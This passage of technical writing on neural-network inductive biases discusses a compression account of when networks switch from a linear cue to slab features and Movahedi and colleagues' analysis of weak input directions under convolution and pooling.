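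The noisy slab experiment of 2020 found no switch at 40,000 examples, but the compression account does not necessarily predict one there. The linear coordinate gave no information on 10% of the examples, so ignoring the slabs added about 0.1 bits per example to the length of the encoded labels, or 4,000 bits in total. A network that performs at chance on its first n slab examples uses about n bits to encode their labels before it learns the slab rule, so the predicted switch would come at roughly 10n examples.

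The same networks could learn the slabs alone from 40,000 examples. If the minimum they needed, n, was at least 4,000, the switch would come somewhere between 40,000 and 400,000 examples. Measuring n and then training on a larger sample would test the account. If the networks still had not switched well beyond 10n examples, that would show that gradient training gets stuck on the linear cue even when the slab rule gives the shorter description.

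In Boursier and Flammarion's regression experiments, more data made the network more linear instead of less. This is also consistent with the compression account, because the true rule was linear and the nonlinear detail came from fitting noise.

### Directions to which the architecture responds weakly

Some architectures respond much more strongly to certain input directions than to others, even before training. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, measure this with the matrix

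G₀ = E[∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ],

where ∇ₓf is the gradient of the output with respect to the input and E averages over random initial weights and inputs. For a unit vector u, uᵀG₀u is the average squared rate at which the output changes along u.

Convolution followed by pooling can create a weak direction. In a small example, a convolution with weights θ₁ and θ₂ slides over three inputs, and a pooling layer averages the two results. The output is ½[θ₁x₁ + (θ₁ + θ₂)x₂ + θ₂x₃]. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) to the input leaves the output unchanged, so the network cannot learn a cue along that direction, however strongly the cue predicts the label.

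To test the effect on the choice of cue, Movahedi and colleagues built inputs that contained both a linear and a nonlinear cue:

x = εyu₁ + z + noise.

The first term is a linear cue along u₁, with strength ε. The second, z, lies on a circle around the origin whose radius depends on the class, so separating the classes by z takes a curved boundary. The researchers kept the circles in a plane of strong response, moved u₁ from the strongest directions of G₀ to the weakest, and measured how accurately the trained network classified each cue separately.

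When u₁ was a strong direction, the networks classified the linear cue perfectly and did no better than chance on the circles. As the response along u₁ weakened, they relied increasingly on the circles. This happened in LeNet (a small convolutional network), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Unlike in OrthoP, the linear cue remained in the input throughout.

The evidence for this change of cue comes only from experiments on networks deeper than two layers. Movahedi and colleagues prove related results about the start of training in simple networks, but they only conjecture that the weak directions stay weak until training ends. Their experiments were small, with at most a few million parameters and often about 5,000 examples per class.

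Ordinary two-layer ReLU networks have no weak directions of this kind. Movahedi and colleagues prove that G₀ is a multiple of the identity matrix for fully connected ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights, so rotating the linear cue would have no effect, but rescaling it would. If a fixed layer before the two-layer network multiplies x₁ by a small factor, the response along x₁ falls, which affects training in the same way as shrinking the linear gap in the data. On the noise-free 3-slab without biases, a small enough factor would therefore make the fastest-growing units use the slab.
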